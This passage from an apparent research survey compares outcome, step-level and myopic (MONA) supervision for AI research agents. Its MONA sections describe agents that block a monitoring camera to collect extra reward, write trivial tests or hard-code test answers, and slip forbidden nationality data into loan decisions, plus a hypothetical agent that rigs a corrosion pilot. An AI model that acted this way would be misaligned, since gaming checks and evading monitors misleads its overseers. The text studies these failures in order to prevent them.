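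Where outcomes are available, theory gives no reason to expect a lasting advantage for either outcome or step supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that, if the data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from outcomes requires no more data than learning from steps, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The paper attributes any gap found in experiments to the limitations of the algorithms used. In mathematics that factor may be tolerable, because a computer can produce thousands more solutions overnight. But if it grew with the square of the number of steps, an agent learning from the outcomes of ten-step projects could need up to 100 times as many examples, and in a laboratory each example would be an entire project.

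## Step scores derived from outcomes, and machine-checked proofs

Human labels for individual steps are expensive, so researchers also compute step scores from final answers. A model completes the solution from a given step many times, and the step's score depends on how often the model reaches the right answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labeled about 440,000 math solutions this way, roughly four times as much data as Lightman and colleagues had collected from people.

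### Counting right answers

Wang and colleagues define a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. They had a model finish each solution eight times from every step. A "hard" label is 1 if at least one of the eight continuations reaches the correct answer, and a "soft" label is the fraction that do.

Suppose a solver gets a problem right in two of eight attempts when it starts from the question. It then writes four steps, with these invented results:

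| Step | Right answers in eight continuations | Hard label | Soft label | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the right equation | 6 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| Restates the equation | 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| Notices the slip and corrects it | 6 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.625 |

The hard label counts the slip as a good step because one continuation happened to recover from it. Extra continuations make this error more likely. If each has a 10% chance of recovering, the hard label will be wrong about the slip 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% of the time with eight. When Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand, the hard labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more.

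Scoring steps by the change in success rate is more lenient toward mistakes than DeepMind's annotation rule, because the solver's slip and its correction cancel out. A solver can try something, find that it doesn't work and go back without ending up with a lower total. Under DeepMind's rule, the solver would have earned nothing for noticing its slip.

Wang and colleagues also used their PRM to train solvers. One 7-billion-parameter model improved from 28.6% to 33.0% on the MATH problems, compared with 31.3% when an ORM supplied the reward. But an ORM only estimates whether an answer is right, and Zhang and colleagues compared their rewards with a check against the true answers. They trained their reward models on the same kind of automatic labels. Their ordinary PRM did worse than the check, while their reward tied to the outcome did at least as well. The labels can be useful, but a developer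 who turns them into rewards carelessly may lose the benefit.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's score should be the change it makes in the success rate. A soft label mixes the quality of the step with the quality of the position it started from, which is why restating the equation scores 0.75. In their example, a search can keep only a few partial solutions. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. If the search ranks steps by the resulting success rate, it keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one.

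It also matters which model's success rate the score measures. If it is the solver's own, adding the score to the outcome reward has no further effect on training, because the standard algorithm already makes the same comparison. Setlur and colleagues therefore use the success rate of another model, which they call the prover, to measure progress.

The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a step raises the solver's chance of success from 10% to 30%. If the prover makes four attempts like the solver's and succeeds when any of them is right, its chance rises from 34% to 76%, so the step's effect is easy to see. With 32 attempts, its chance rises only from 97% to almost 100%. Four attempts worked best in most of the search experiments. A 27-billion-parameter solver benefited more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from one its own size.

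An expert overseer who rates steps by how well they could finish the project themselves may see little difference between two steps, because they could succeed after either. But the agent's success might depend on which step it takes.

When Setlur and colleagues added progress scores to the outcome reward, their solvers became more than 7% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone and learned about six times as efficiently. They also solved more of the problems that the original solver had missed in 256 attempts. Progress scores reward the helpful steps in a failed attempt, which training on outcomes alone would penalize. That would be valuable in research, where a failed project may contain much good work.

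### Scores that carry results backwards

These successes are poor evidence for MONA, however, because the scores come from what happens after a step, and a MONA overseer has to judge the step without seeing that.

The difference also affects safety. Suppose the agent in the coating project makes the salt solution too weak during its pilot experiment. Nearly every continuation then ends in a measured success, so the pilot gets a high score. A developer could set the optimization horizon to zero and still train the agent to rig the test, because the pilot's score already reflects the later results. Freezing the scoring model before training wouldn't solve this if the model had already learned that such pilots lead to success. The danger is smaller in math, because a solver can't change the answer it has to match.

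Counting successes also takes much less work in math. Running eight continuations from each step of a ten-step project would mean finishing the project 80 times. If finishing it took a week each time, this would take more than a year and a half unless the laboratory could run many copies at once. An overseer would usually have to estimate the success rate instead, with far less evidence. Setlur and colleagues' results show that good estimates would be very useful to an agent, but not whether an overseer could produce them.

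### How much an outcome reveals

We can learn a lot about steps from outcomes even without any continuations. Suppose projects score 5 with a broad survey and a long pilot, 3 with a broad survey and a short pilot, 4 with a narrow survey and a long pilot, and 2 with a narrow survey and a short pilot. Although nobody has scored the individual steps, the totals show that a broad survey is worth 1 point more than a narrow one, and a long pilot 2 points more than a short one.

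The main theorem of *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* generalizes this idea. A learner finds the step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals, then gives them to any algorithm that learns from step rewards. Errors in different steps' rewards might cancel in some totals, but they can't cancel in every total if the steps appear in enough different combinations. Learning from outcomes therefore takes at most polynomially more data than learning from steps.

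The theorem assumes that the data cover the actions the learner needs to evaluate. For each action in each situation, one divides how often the desired policy would take it by how often it appears in the data. The largest ratio determines how much data the learner needs. If the desired policy runs a risky experiment in half its projects but only 5% of past projects included it, the ratio is 10. If no past project included it, the theorem guarantees nothing. An agent would therefore learn little about speculative research from records of cautious research, even if somebody had scored every step.

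Different projects also have to pass through the same situations. A language model's situation is usually everything it has read and written so far, which is almost never the same twice. The relevant ratio is then the one for the entire history, which can be very large. If each of ten steps is twice as likely under the desired policy as in the data, the ratio for the whole sequence is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. An agent that works from a full record of its project would have the same problem, so the theorem is much less reassuring for such an agent than it first appears.

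The result also applies only to data that somebody has already collected. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied agents that have to explore. They found an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes in a broad class of problems. But they constructed a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes alone grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters. With step rewards, it grows only with the square of that number. Step feedback could therefore be an advantage for a research agent, which has to gather much of its own data. However, the step rewards in this problem are correct, and an overseer's scores may not be.

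### Advantages as step scores

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* also supports Setlur and colleagues' choice of score. Their measure of progress is an advantage function:

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

Here μ is any policy, such as the prover's. V^μ(s) is the expected total reward from following μ, starting in situation s. Q^μ(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in s and following μ afterwards. The advantage is Q^μ(s,a) − V^μ(s), which is how much better action a is than what μ would do on average.

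The paper proves that an agent can use the advantages of any policy μ as its step rewards and still learn the best policy for the original task. Over a whole project, the advantages add up, on average, to the amount by which the agent outperforms μ, so maximizing their sum maximizes the agent's performance even if μ is mediocre. Q-values don't have this property, and the paper constructs a case in which an agent that maximizes them loses at least a third of the largest possible reward. This could also happen with the soft labels in the table, since a solver rewarded with them could collect another 0.75 each time it restated the equation.

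As with potential-based bonuses, this guarantee doesn't extend to a myopic agent, which only compares the actions available now. V^μ(s) is the same for all these actions, so the agent makes the same choice whether the overseer reports advantages or Q-values. That choice is only a one-step improvement on μ, so a poor μ can lead to poor choices.

### Checkers trained only on outcomes

Outcome training can also produce a better overseer. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Fan, Cong and colleagues trained models to judge other models' solutions. The judge wrote out its reasoning, labeled each step as valid or invalid, and predicted whether the final answer was right. Only the prediction about the final answer affected its reward.

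The judge nevertheless became better at labeling steps. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a math solution, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on 3,200 solutions. Checking the steps helped it predict the outcome, so the training reinforced careful checking. When Fan and colleagues had a similar model give its labels without reasoning first, its step labels improved by only 0.7 points. Another model got better at predicting outcomes, but its step labels eventually got worse, apparently because it had found a shortcut.

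The gains were smaller for agent tasks such as searching for information and using software tools. The same 4-billion-parameter model found the first error in 49.1% of cases after training, up from 43.7%. Two other models improved by 2.5 and 4.5 points. Fan and colleagues explain that a math answer usually depends on whether each step is valid, but an agent may fail because it left something out, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively. In these cases there may be no faulty step to find.

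Research resembles the agent tasks in this respect. A project may fail because nobody ran a control experiment, even though every recorded experiment was sound. A judge trained on outcomes might learn that such projects tend to fail, but not which step to criticize.

### Training a proof verifier

A proof has no final number to compare with a known answer, and a gap in the middle is a flaw even if the theorem is correct. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the developers therefore trained a model to verify whole proofs and used it to guide the training of a proof-writing model. To discourage the verifier from inventing errors, they added "meta-verification", a check on whether the problems it reports are real. They also rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it.

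As the writer improves, its proofs become harder to judge. DeepSeek responded by using more computing power for verification, which let it label difficult proofs and train the verifier further without human annotators. Training then alternated between the verifier and the writer. This partly answers DeepSeek's earlier complaint that models learn to exploit a PRM and that retraining it takes too many resources. The resulting model performed strongly on competition mathematics.

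This approach requires a rigorous proof, but the writer doesn't have to be right the first time. It can make a mistake in a draft and still earn a high reward if it finds the mistake before submitting the proof. A myopic overseer who scored every line as it appeared would give the writer less freedom to do this.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two independent groups declared "full confidence" in it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

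Lean can't check whether the statement at the top of a file is really the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to. Mathematicians could compare it with a standard version, which Loeffler and Stoll had written for Lean's main mathematical library (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025).

Alpöge says that he guided the approach at first. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogous result in an easier setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The method depends on calculus in a way that breaks down for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he filled this gap with a series of transformations and that Claude determined its length. In a note quoted by Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".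 The note includes a timeline that runs from October 6 to November 16.

IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics Claude did and warned that his description of parts of the argument might make no sense. He generated a version in ordinary mathematical writing, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 100 pages a day, an overseer would need almost seven years to read it.

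The proof shows that a major discovery can be made under strict checking of every step, even when the steps are too many or too hard for a person to follow. This weakens one version of the Move 37 objection. An overseer who insists on understanding each step may block a discovery, but a machine can do the checking if the overseer requires only that each step be valid.

It is much weaker evidence about step-by-step approval. Lean would have accepted a valid step that had nothing to do with prime numbers. Alpöge chose the initial direction, and Claude later made important choices that he couldn't fully evaluate. If Claude had needed his approval for each one, the work might have taken much longer. But his early guidance suggests that an overseer can contribute a great deal by judging a few large decisions. His account doesn't favor either form of training, because it describes how he worked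 with Claude, not how Anthropic trained it.

### Correctness and promise

An overseer can check whether a step is correct by looking at the work before it. If a solver divides both sides of an equation by x − 1, for example, the overseer only has to know whether x could be 1. But whether the division is a good idea depends on what the solver does with the result, which the overseer has to predict or wait to see.

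Restating the equation is a correct step, but it may have no promise. An incorrect step may still be promising, and Setlur and colleagues suggest that a solver sometimes needs to write incorrect steps to find the answer. For example, a flawed attempt at a proof may reveal which assumption is missing.

The coating project requires both kinds of judgment. The overseer can check whether the agent cleaned the samples, mixed the salt solution to the right strength and measured the rust properly. These checks would catch the rigged test without requiring foresight. But the overseer couldn't use them to decide whether to run another pilot on small samples or go straight to a full-size part. That choice depends on how likely the coating is to peel, which nobody knows yet.

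Checking correctness is harder in a laboratory than in Lean. A contaminated sample may not show up in the record, and no program can certify an experiment from its description. A proof establishes its theorem if every step is valid, but a hundred sound experiments may still not settle a scientific question.

Rewarding correctness alone would also make a poor research agent. Suppose the agent can choose between an easy experiment that it gets right 99% of the time, with a result worth 1, and a difficult one that it gets right 80% of the time, with a result worth 50. A myopic agent rewarded only for correct work would choose the easy experiment, although the difficult one is worth about 40 times as much on average. An agent that also learned from outcomes could discover this after enough attempts, but a myopic agent would need an overseer who could predict that the difficult experiment was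 worth trying. Success at checking proofs is little evidence of that ability.

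## Experiments on myopic training

The mathematics experiments mostly changed what the overseer scored. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA by keeping the scores the same and changing only the optimization horizon. They ran two short tasks with language models and a longer one in a gridworld, where an agent moves between the squares of a small board.

As expected, the myopic agents earned less measured reward. This is weak evidence about productivity, because the researchers chose tasks in which the measured reward was wrong.

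### Programs and their tests

In the coding task, the agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a description of a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the program. An unchanging copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was based on the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length.

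An agent can exploit this by writing correct tests of trivial cases. For example, if the program should count certain items in a list and every test uses an empty list, a program that always returns zero will pass. The length penalty increased the incentive to do this. At 0.002 per character, an honest program of 300 characters loses 0.6 and a trivial one of 100 characters loses 0.2. If passing all the tests earns 1 and good marks for the tests add 0.1, the honest agent earns 0.5 in total and the other earns 0.9. Ordinary training credits that difference to the choice of tests, whereas under MONA writing the tests earns 0.1 in either case.

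Ordinary training taught the agents to write trivial tests. The MONA agents also tried trivial tests during training but did not learn to prefer them. The ordinarily trained agents earned more measured reward than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on held-out tests, which were not used in training. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method and plotted the scores as curves without stating the final values, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size.

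Filan asked why the tests hadn't become trivial, if trivial tests scored just as well as thorough ones. Lindner thought the scoring model probably gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considered the bias realistic, because a person who couldn't judge the tests properly would still find it odd if they were all the same. MONA's success in this task may therefore have depended on a slight, unintended preference for thorough tests. If a research overseer slightly preferred the wrong experiments, MONA would perform worse.

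The overseer also had an advantage over the agent. Gemini already solved such problems well, so to leave room for improvement in training, the researchers told the agent that it was "a bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. They didn't give the overseer this instruction. In the comments on their forum post, Farquhar and colleagues said they would expect the same result with a less capable overseer, because it is easy to tell whether a single test is correct. Judging whether a single experiment is worth running is usually much harder.

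MONA cannot prevent a hack that takes only one step. Some agents wrote programs that recognized each test and returned the expected answer, though the length penalty outweighed any reward they gained from this. Lindner told Filan that this hack was more common under ordinary training, but that MONA wasn't meant to fix it.

### Loan decisions

The second language task used invented loan applications. The agent summarized an application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. It was not supposed to consider the applicant's nationality, and another model penalized any mention of it in the summary. An agent that followed the rule could make the right decision at most 70% of the time, by checking whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so this agent's average reward could be at most 0.4.

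Across five training runs, the MONA agents reached roughly this level. Ordinary training scored higher by using the forbidden information, so the difference doesn't measure how much a short horizon lowers performance. If that information had been allowed, a MONA agent could have copied the nationality into its summary and learned to use it when making the decision.

More surprisingly, the MONA agents made good decisions even though the summary was scored only on nationality and nothing rewarded an agent for including the facts it would need later. Lindner told Filan that this had surprised the team too. Each application contained only about five to ten relevant facts and the summary could be any length, so the agent typically repeated everything that seemed relevant. Lindner expected performance to drop if the application were long and the summary short. In that case, he would have added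 a score for whether the summary contained the relevant information.

A literature survey is much closer to that harder case. The agent may read hundreds of papers and has to leave out most of their contents. It may not be clear until a later experiment whether the agent kept the right findings. An overseer can check that the survey describes each paper accurately, but also has to predict which findings the project will need.

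A reader asked whether the overseer could have done these tasks as well as the agent. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that performance on the true measure rose during MONA training in both tasks. In the loan task, the overseer and the agent started as the same model, so the agent ended up better than its overseer would have been. Part of the improvement came from feedback on whether each loan decision was right, which no AI had produced. A myopic agent can learn from such results when they arrive within the step, but many research steps produce no result that a program can grade.

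### Horizon and noise in the gridworld

The gridworld has two boxes and a hole on a board of 16 squares. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box falling in. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, so an agent that does the task as intended can earn slightly less than 1. But an agent that first blocks the camera's view with a box can then push both boxes into the hole and earn nearly 2.

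Farquhar and colleagues count the present step as part of the horizon, so MONA has a horizon of 1 and ordinary training has a horizon of 50, the maximum length of an episode. To produce approval, they calculated the best policy for pushing in a single box and rated each action by how well that policy would do afterwards. These ratings were close to ideal, and the researchers then simulated worse overseers by adding random noise to them. The highest noise level they describe had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box.

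With perfect approval, the fully myopic agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where blocking it would soon increase its reward and eventually from all of them. With noisy approval, an agent with a very short horizon often failed to get any box into the hole, but a somewhat longer horizon corrected this. Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 worked well and that the agent started hacking at longer ones.

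The range of safe horizons narrows as approval gets worse. Suppose an agent needs six steps to push a box into the hole and 16 to get more reward by blocking the camera. With excellent approval, any horizon from 1 to 15 works, because the overseer guides the agent to the hole. With useless approval, the horizon must be long enough to include the reward, so only horizons from 6 to 15 work. Worse approval raises the lower limit but hardly changes the upper one, which depends on how long the hack takes.

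Poor approval can also be worse than none. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon before it could do the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. Both the honest task and the hack took longer on larger boards, but the overall pattern stayed the same. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed up to three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could safely be. A developer who doesn't know which hacks are possible would have to guess the longest safe horizon conservatively.

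The gridworld has a safe range of horizons because honest work is rewarded sooner than cheating. In research, cheating may be rewarded sooner. If the agent in the coating project weakens its salt solution during the pilot, it benefits in the next trial, but it may not benefit from an honest pilot until a second coating succeeds. Any horizon long enough to reinforce the honest pilot would also reinforce the rigged one. The developer would then have to rely on the overseer's approval to distinguish them, and could not make up for a poor overseer by extending the horizon.

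The noise was also "pretty benign", as Lindner put it, because random errors seldom favor the particular sequence of moves that leads to a hack. He thought consistent biases could be more of a problem, though he expected looking a few more steps ahead would often overcome an overseer's ordinary mistakes. That may not be enough in a long project, since a small but constant preference for safe work can stop an agent from ever exploring. Farquhar and colleagues did not test an overseer with such a preference.

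Most of these results come from exact calculations, not trained neural networks. In a smaller set of runs with a network, MONA again learned the intended behavior, while two of three ordinary runs learned to block the camera. A network that initially always blocked the camera stopped doing so under MONA about as quickly as a new one learned the task. Lindner told Filan that MONA also seemed to improve exploration in some experiments. Agents found good first steps more easily and then explored from there, so they needed less data. This could offset some of the cost of MONA, although he expected the approval to be expensive.

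### Counting a few later rewards

The intermediate horizons are a variant of MONA called M-step myopia. At step i, the agent tries to maximize:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^{I}(s_j, a_j)\right] + r^{A}(s_{i+M+1}, a_{i+M+1})$$

The sum covers the immediate rewards for the present step and the next M steps, and then uses the overseer's approval for the following step in place of all later rewards. If M is 2 when the agent writes its survey of coatings, the survey gets credit for the results of the pilot and the first full-size trial, and for how promising the second trial looks to the overseer, but not for whether the coating holds.

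Discounting later rewards would shorten the horizon less sharply than M-step myopia does. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away still has 35% of its original weight, whereas with M-step myopia and M at 5 it has none.

However, rewards beyond the cutoff can still affect earlier steps indirectly. If M is 1, the reward at step 4 doesn't count towards step 2, but it does affect what the agent learns to do at step 3, which changes the reward credited to step 2. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict, though they think it is probably less dangerous than optimizing for the distant reward directly.

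### Where approval comes from

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, listed here roughly from safest to least safe. Approval that depends more on real results lets the agent earn more measured reward, but also makes it more likely to learn a hack.

| Basis for approving a step | Effect on performance | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how they would finish the project themselves | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out | One of the safest options |
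| Overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Allows plans the overseer can recognize as good | Still quite safe |
| A stronger forecaster makes the prediction | Allows plans the overseer couldn't judge alone | The forecaster may count on a hack without saying so |
| Overseer finishes the project, or a simulation of it, and uses the result | Adds information from results | The overseer may complete a hack unknowingly |
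| Agent finishes the project in a simulator | Close to ordinary training if the simulator is good | Prevents only hacks the simulator can't reproduce |
| Agent finishes the real project | The same as ordinary training | No benefit |

Farquhar and colleagues think the overseer should often rate a step on the assumption that the agent will continue, and they used this method for their two language tasks.

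A stronger forecaster could let the overseer approve more ambitious research, but the overseer may not learn the reason for a favorable forecast. In the coating project, traders in a prediction market might notice that the salt solution is too weak and bet that the coating will pass. The overseer would see only the favorable forecast. Filan observed that the danger comes from an overseer who correctly predicts a high reward but misses how the agent will get it. An overseer who can't foresee the reward won't approve the hack, and neither will one who sees exactly how it works.

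When approval is based on results, a hack can raise it, just as a hack can raise step scores computed from final answers. Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the result served as approval for the agent's summary. The agent went back to using the forbidden information, even though it was still optimizing only one step.

Anyone who wants a productive research agent must therefore choose whether the overseer's approval should take real results into account. Including them would correct an overseer who undervalues unusual experiments, but it would also give up much of the safety that justified a short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to test which method best balances safety and creativity in a realistic setting.

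### Learning to approve

In March 2026, the independent researcher Heath (2026) reported initial experiments in the same gridworld in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath confirmed the original contrast using data the MONA team had released, without repeating the full training runs, and then replaced the near-ideal approval with a learned version. One simple statistical model predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behavior, another predicted how likely it was to lead to a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions.

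| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it failed to do the task about 88% of the time. Most of this loss of performance may come from lack of training. The best run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most versions only once. An agent that can barely push a box also has little opportunity to hack by blocking the camera. Heath acknowledges that the approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, in which case the absence of hacking would be little evidence about MONA.

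The learned approval also depended on knowing what a hack looks like, since one of the models had to predict hacks. But MONA's main attraction is that it should work even when the overseer can't recognize a hack. Someone training an overseer for research would have plenty of examples of ordinary experiments, but none of undiscovered forms of cheating.

Heath suggests automated science as a future test. An overseer who rewarded statistically significant results would encourage an agent to collect data selectively or keep changing its hypothesis until something looked significant. An overseer who rewarded only following a preregistered plan might restrict the agent too much for it to discover anything. MONA could use a better overseer than either of these, since approval can also depend on how informative an experiment is likely to be, whatever its result.

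### Tests still missing

None of these tasks required a discovery. The programming problems were basic, a simple rule gave the best legitimate loan decisions, and the researchers had already calculated how to push in the box. The language tasks had only two steps, so they could not show whether errors in approval accumulate over a long project. Lindner told Filan that the experiments had hardly shown a tradeoff between safety and performance, because MONA did better whenever the researchers measured what they actually wanted. These results are good evidence that myopic training can increase valid output where an agent would otherwise corrupt its own evaluation, but very weak evidence about research where the evaluation is sound and the difficulty is finding something new.

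Farquhar and colleagues had wanted to use more realistic tasks, including more complex coding and settings with several agents. But the language models of the time explored so poorly that even ordinary training over many steps didn't work. When a reader asked for tests on tasks that hadn't been chosen for being easy to hack, they agreed that such tests were needed and thought they had become more feasible, but the core team had moved on to other work.

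Farquhar and colleagues also advised against using MONA on the AI systems of 2025. They thought those systems were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify a possible loss of performance. They recommended first improving monitoring for reward hacking. They argue for using MONA on much more capable systems, for which they expect monitoring to be insufficient.

Developers have generally kept long horizons since then. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) reports that developers who train language agents on final results typically don't discount later rewards at all, the opposite of MONA's approach. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes experiments where small models benefited from staged rewards and extra exploration, while larger ones learned faster from simpler rewards. Results from a model like Gemini 1.5 Flash may therefore not carry over to much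 larger research agents, even if the tasks were more realistic.

Filan proposed a cleaner test of how far an agent can surpass its overseer. Researchers could train a Go program with MONA, using approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, and see how much better it becomes than the amateur. Go leaves no room for reward hacking, so any drop in performance compared with ordinary training would be a real loss of ability. Filan noted that human players can often make sense of an AI's surprising opening moves after looking about ten moves ahead, in a game that lasts around 200 moves. A ten-move horizon might therefore recover many of the ideas the amateur would reject at first sight. Lindner liked the proposal, and Filan thought an enterprising graduate student could carry it out.

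## Trials of AI research agents under different supervision

No known study compares training a research agent on its final results with training the same agent on an overseer's approval of each step. Most trials keep the models' training fixed and vary how people or other models supervise them while they work, so these trials are better evidence about run-time supervision than about myopic training. But unlike the math and gridworld experiments, they involve open research questions and experiments that may fail.

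### Holding agents to their plans

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested a kind of process supervision that protects persistence. In Station, a simulated research community, six agents choose their own questions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. A run lasts 300 time steps, called ticks, and each agent responds once per tick. The agents have no internet access or human help during a run.

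One agent becomes the Supervisor and stops doing its own research. After a short period of free exploration, every other agent must send the Supervisor a proposal explaining why a human researcher would care about its question. The agent must then commit to that direction for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor approves most proposals but refuses almost every request to change direction, even after a bug or a negative result. The Supervisor may not suggest topics or give detailed technical advice. Du and Chung also added Meta Reflection, in which each agent stops every 50 ticks to criticize its work as an outside expert would. In response to one prompt, the agent considers whether it has been jumping recklessly between directions or has become stuck on a futile one.

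Approval here covers a whole line of research, so an agent can run many failed experiments without losing permission to continue.

Du and Chung took their questions from three recent machine-learning papers, withheld the results from the agents, and divided each paper's main results into 10 to 12 findings. They then measured what share of these findings the agents' final reports stated and supported with evidence. Station recovered 62.7% on average, while other research systems, with at least as much time for experiments, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%.

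| Question (findings recovered, %) | Station, 300 ticks | Station, 100 ticks | Station without both mechanisms | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing agent form internal plans? | 75.8 | 72.4 | 57.9 | 19.2 |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4 | 70.4 | Not tested | 37.0 |
| How do recurrent neural networks remember when something happened? | 41.9 | 40.7 | Not tested | 11.1 |

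Du and Chung removed the Supervisor and Meta Reflection together, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. It also covered one question in only three runs. The drop from 75.8% to 57.9% is about two of the 11 findings. Without the mechanisms, agents could still detect the game-player's plans inside its network, but they were less likely to alter those plans and see whether its behavior changed. Their projects averaged 55.5 ticks instead of 67.0. The original paper may have been in some of the models' training data, but this can't easily explain the drop, because both versions of Station used the same models.

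Even without the two mechanisms, Station recovered about three times as many findings on this question as the best other system, so most of its lead must come from something else. The systems also differed in their workflow and mix of models, and Du and Chung don't claim to know which difference mattered. Station had already recovered 61.2% of the findings on average after 100 ticks, and later ticks added little. Persistence may have helped agents finish a first line of work more than it helped them build one discovery on another.

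A rediscovery test can't measure how many unexpected findings a supervisor would suppress. Du and Chung asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings. The author gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mainly because they focused on minor details. The Supervisor had instructions to approve such proposals and then hold agents to them, which prolongs work on dull ideas as well as protecting good ones.

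The agents did make a discovery on a question that had no paper to match. They were studying how one language model can pass a preference for cats to another through strings of numbers. When the transfer failed, they found they could restore it by training only the early layers of the second model. Du and Chung then confirmed that this worked for four other animals.

### Giving up too early and too late

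Agents that need nobody's approval don't necessarily explore for longer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which is also one of the models in Station, and had six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and web access. The papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference, knowing that an AI had written them. They gave one AI-written paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

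The agents did all the engineering without help and began with ideas that resembled the authors' own, but both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The personas agent planned to explore three methods over about 42 hours, but stopped exploring after five hours, when it had seen some positive results from the first. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and decided to argue that no such detector could exist, with 110 hours still left. Both agents rejected ideas using small or artificial datasets. Because they tried the boldest ideas first, each hasty rejection left them with a less interesting project.

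Kirgis and colleagues had seen this problem in earlier trials and tried to prevent it by barring the agents from writing their papers for the first 48 hours. However, another model could lift the ban if it judged that the agents had explored enough. Station's Supervisor had much less freedom to release an agent from its commitment. That may be why Station's agents persisted for longer, but the two trials differ too much in their questions and grading to establish this.

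More persistence would have solved only part of the problem. After the second agent decided on a negative result, it revised its paper through ten rounds of AI review, all of which recommended rejection. It added caveats and narrowed its claims, but never started over. The agents needed an overseer who could tell when an idea deserved more time. One who simply forbade changes of direction would have protected the ambitious ideas on the first day, but would also have kept the agent working on a bad paper for the rest of the week.

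These results suggest that step approval would hinder current agents less than critics fear, because they rarely explore at length, which leaves an overseer little to interrupt. The results are weaker evidence about agents that developers have trained on the outcomes of many long projects. The trial also covered only two papers, and the agents had to submit something, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw many of the same problems, though this agent used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses. They planned to test newer models next, which may explore better.

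### What reviewers add

*Agent Laboratory* (2025) compares a research system working alone with the same system under human review. In autonomous mode, it goes from a research idea to a finished paper without help. In co-pilot mode, a researcher reviews the work after each stage, such as the literature review or the experiments, and either lets the system continue or has it repeat the stage with advice. Other researchers then rated the papers:

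| Rating | Autonomous | With human review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 10) | 3.8 | 4.38 | +0.58 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.0 | 2.75 | +0.75 |
| Soundness (out of 4) | 1.9 | 2.38 | +0.48 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.3 | 2.25 | −0.05 |
| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.1 | 2.13 | +0.03 |

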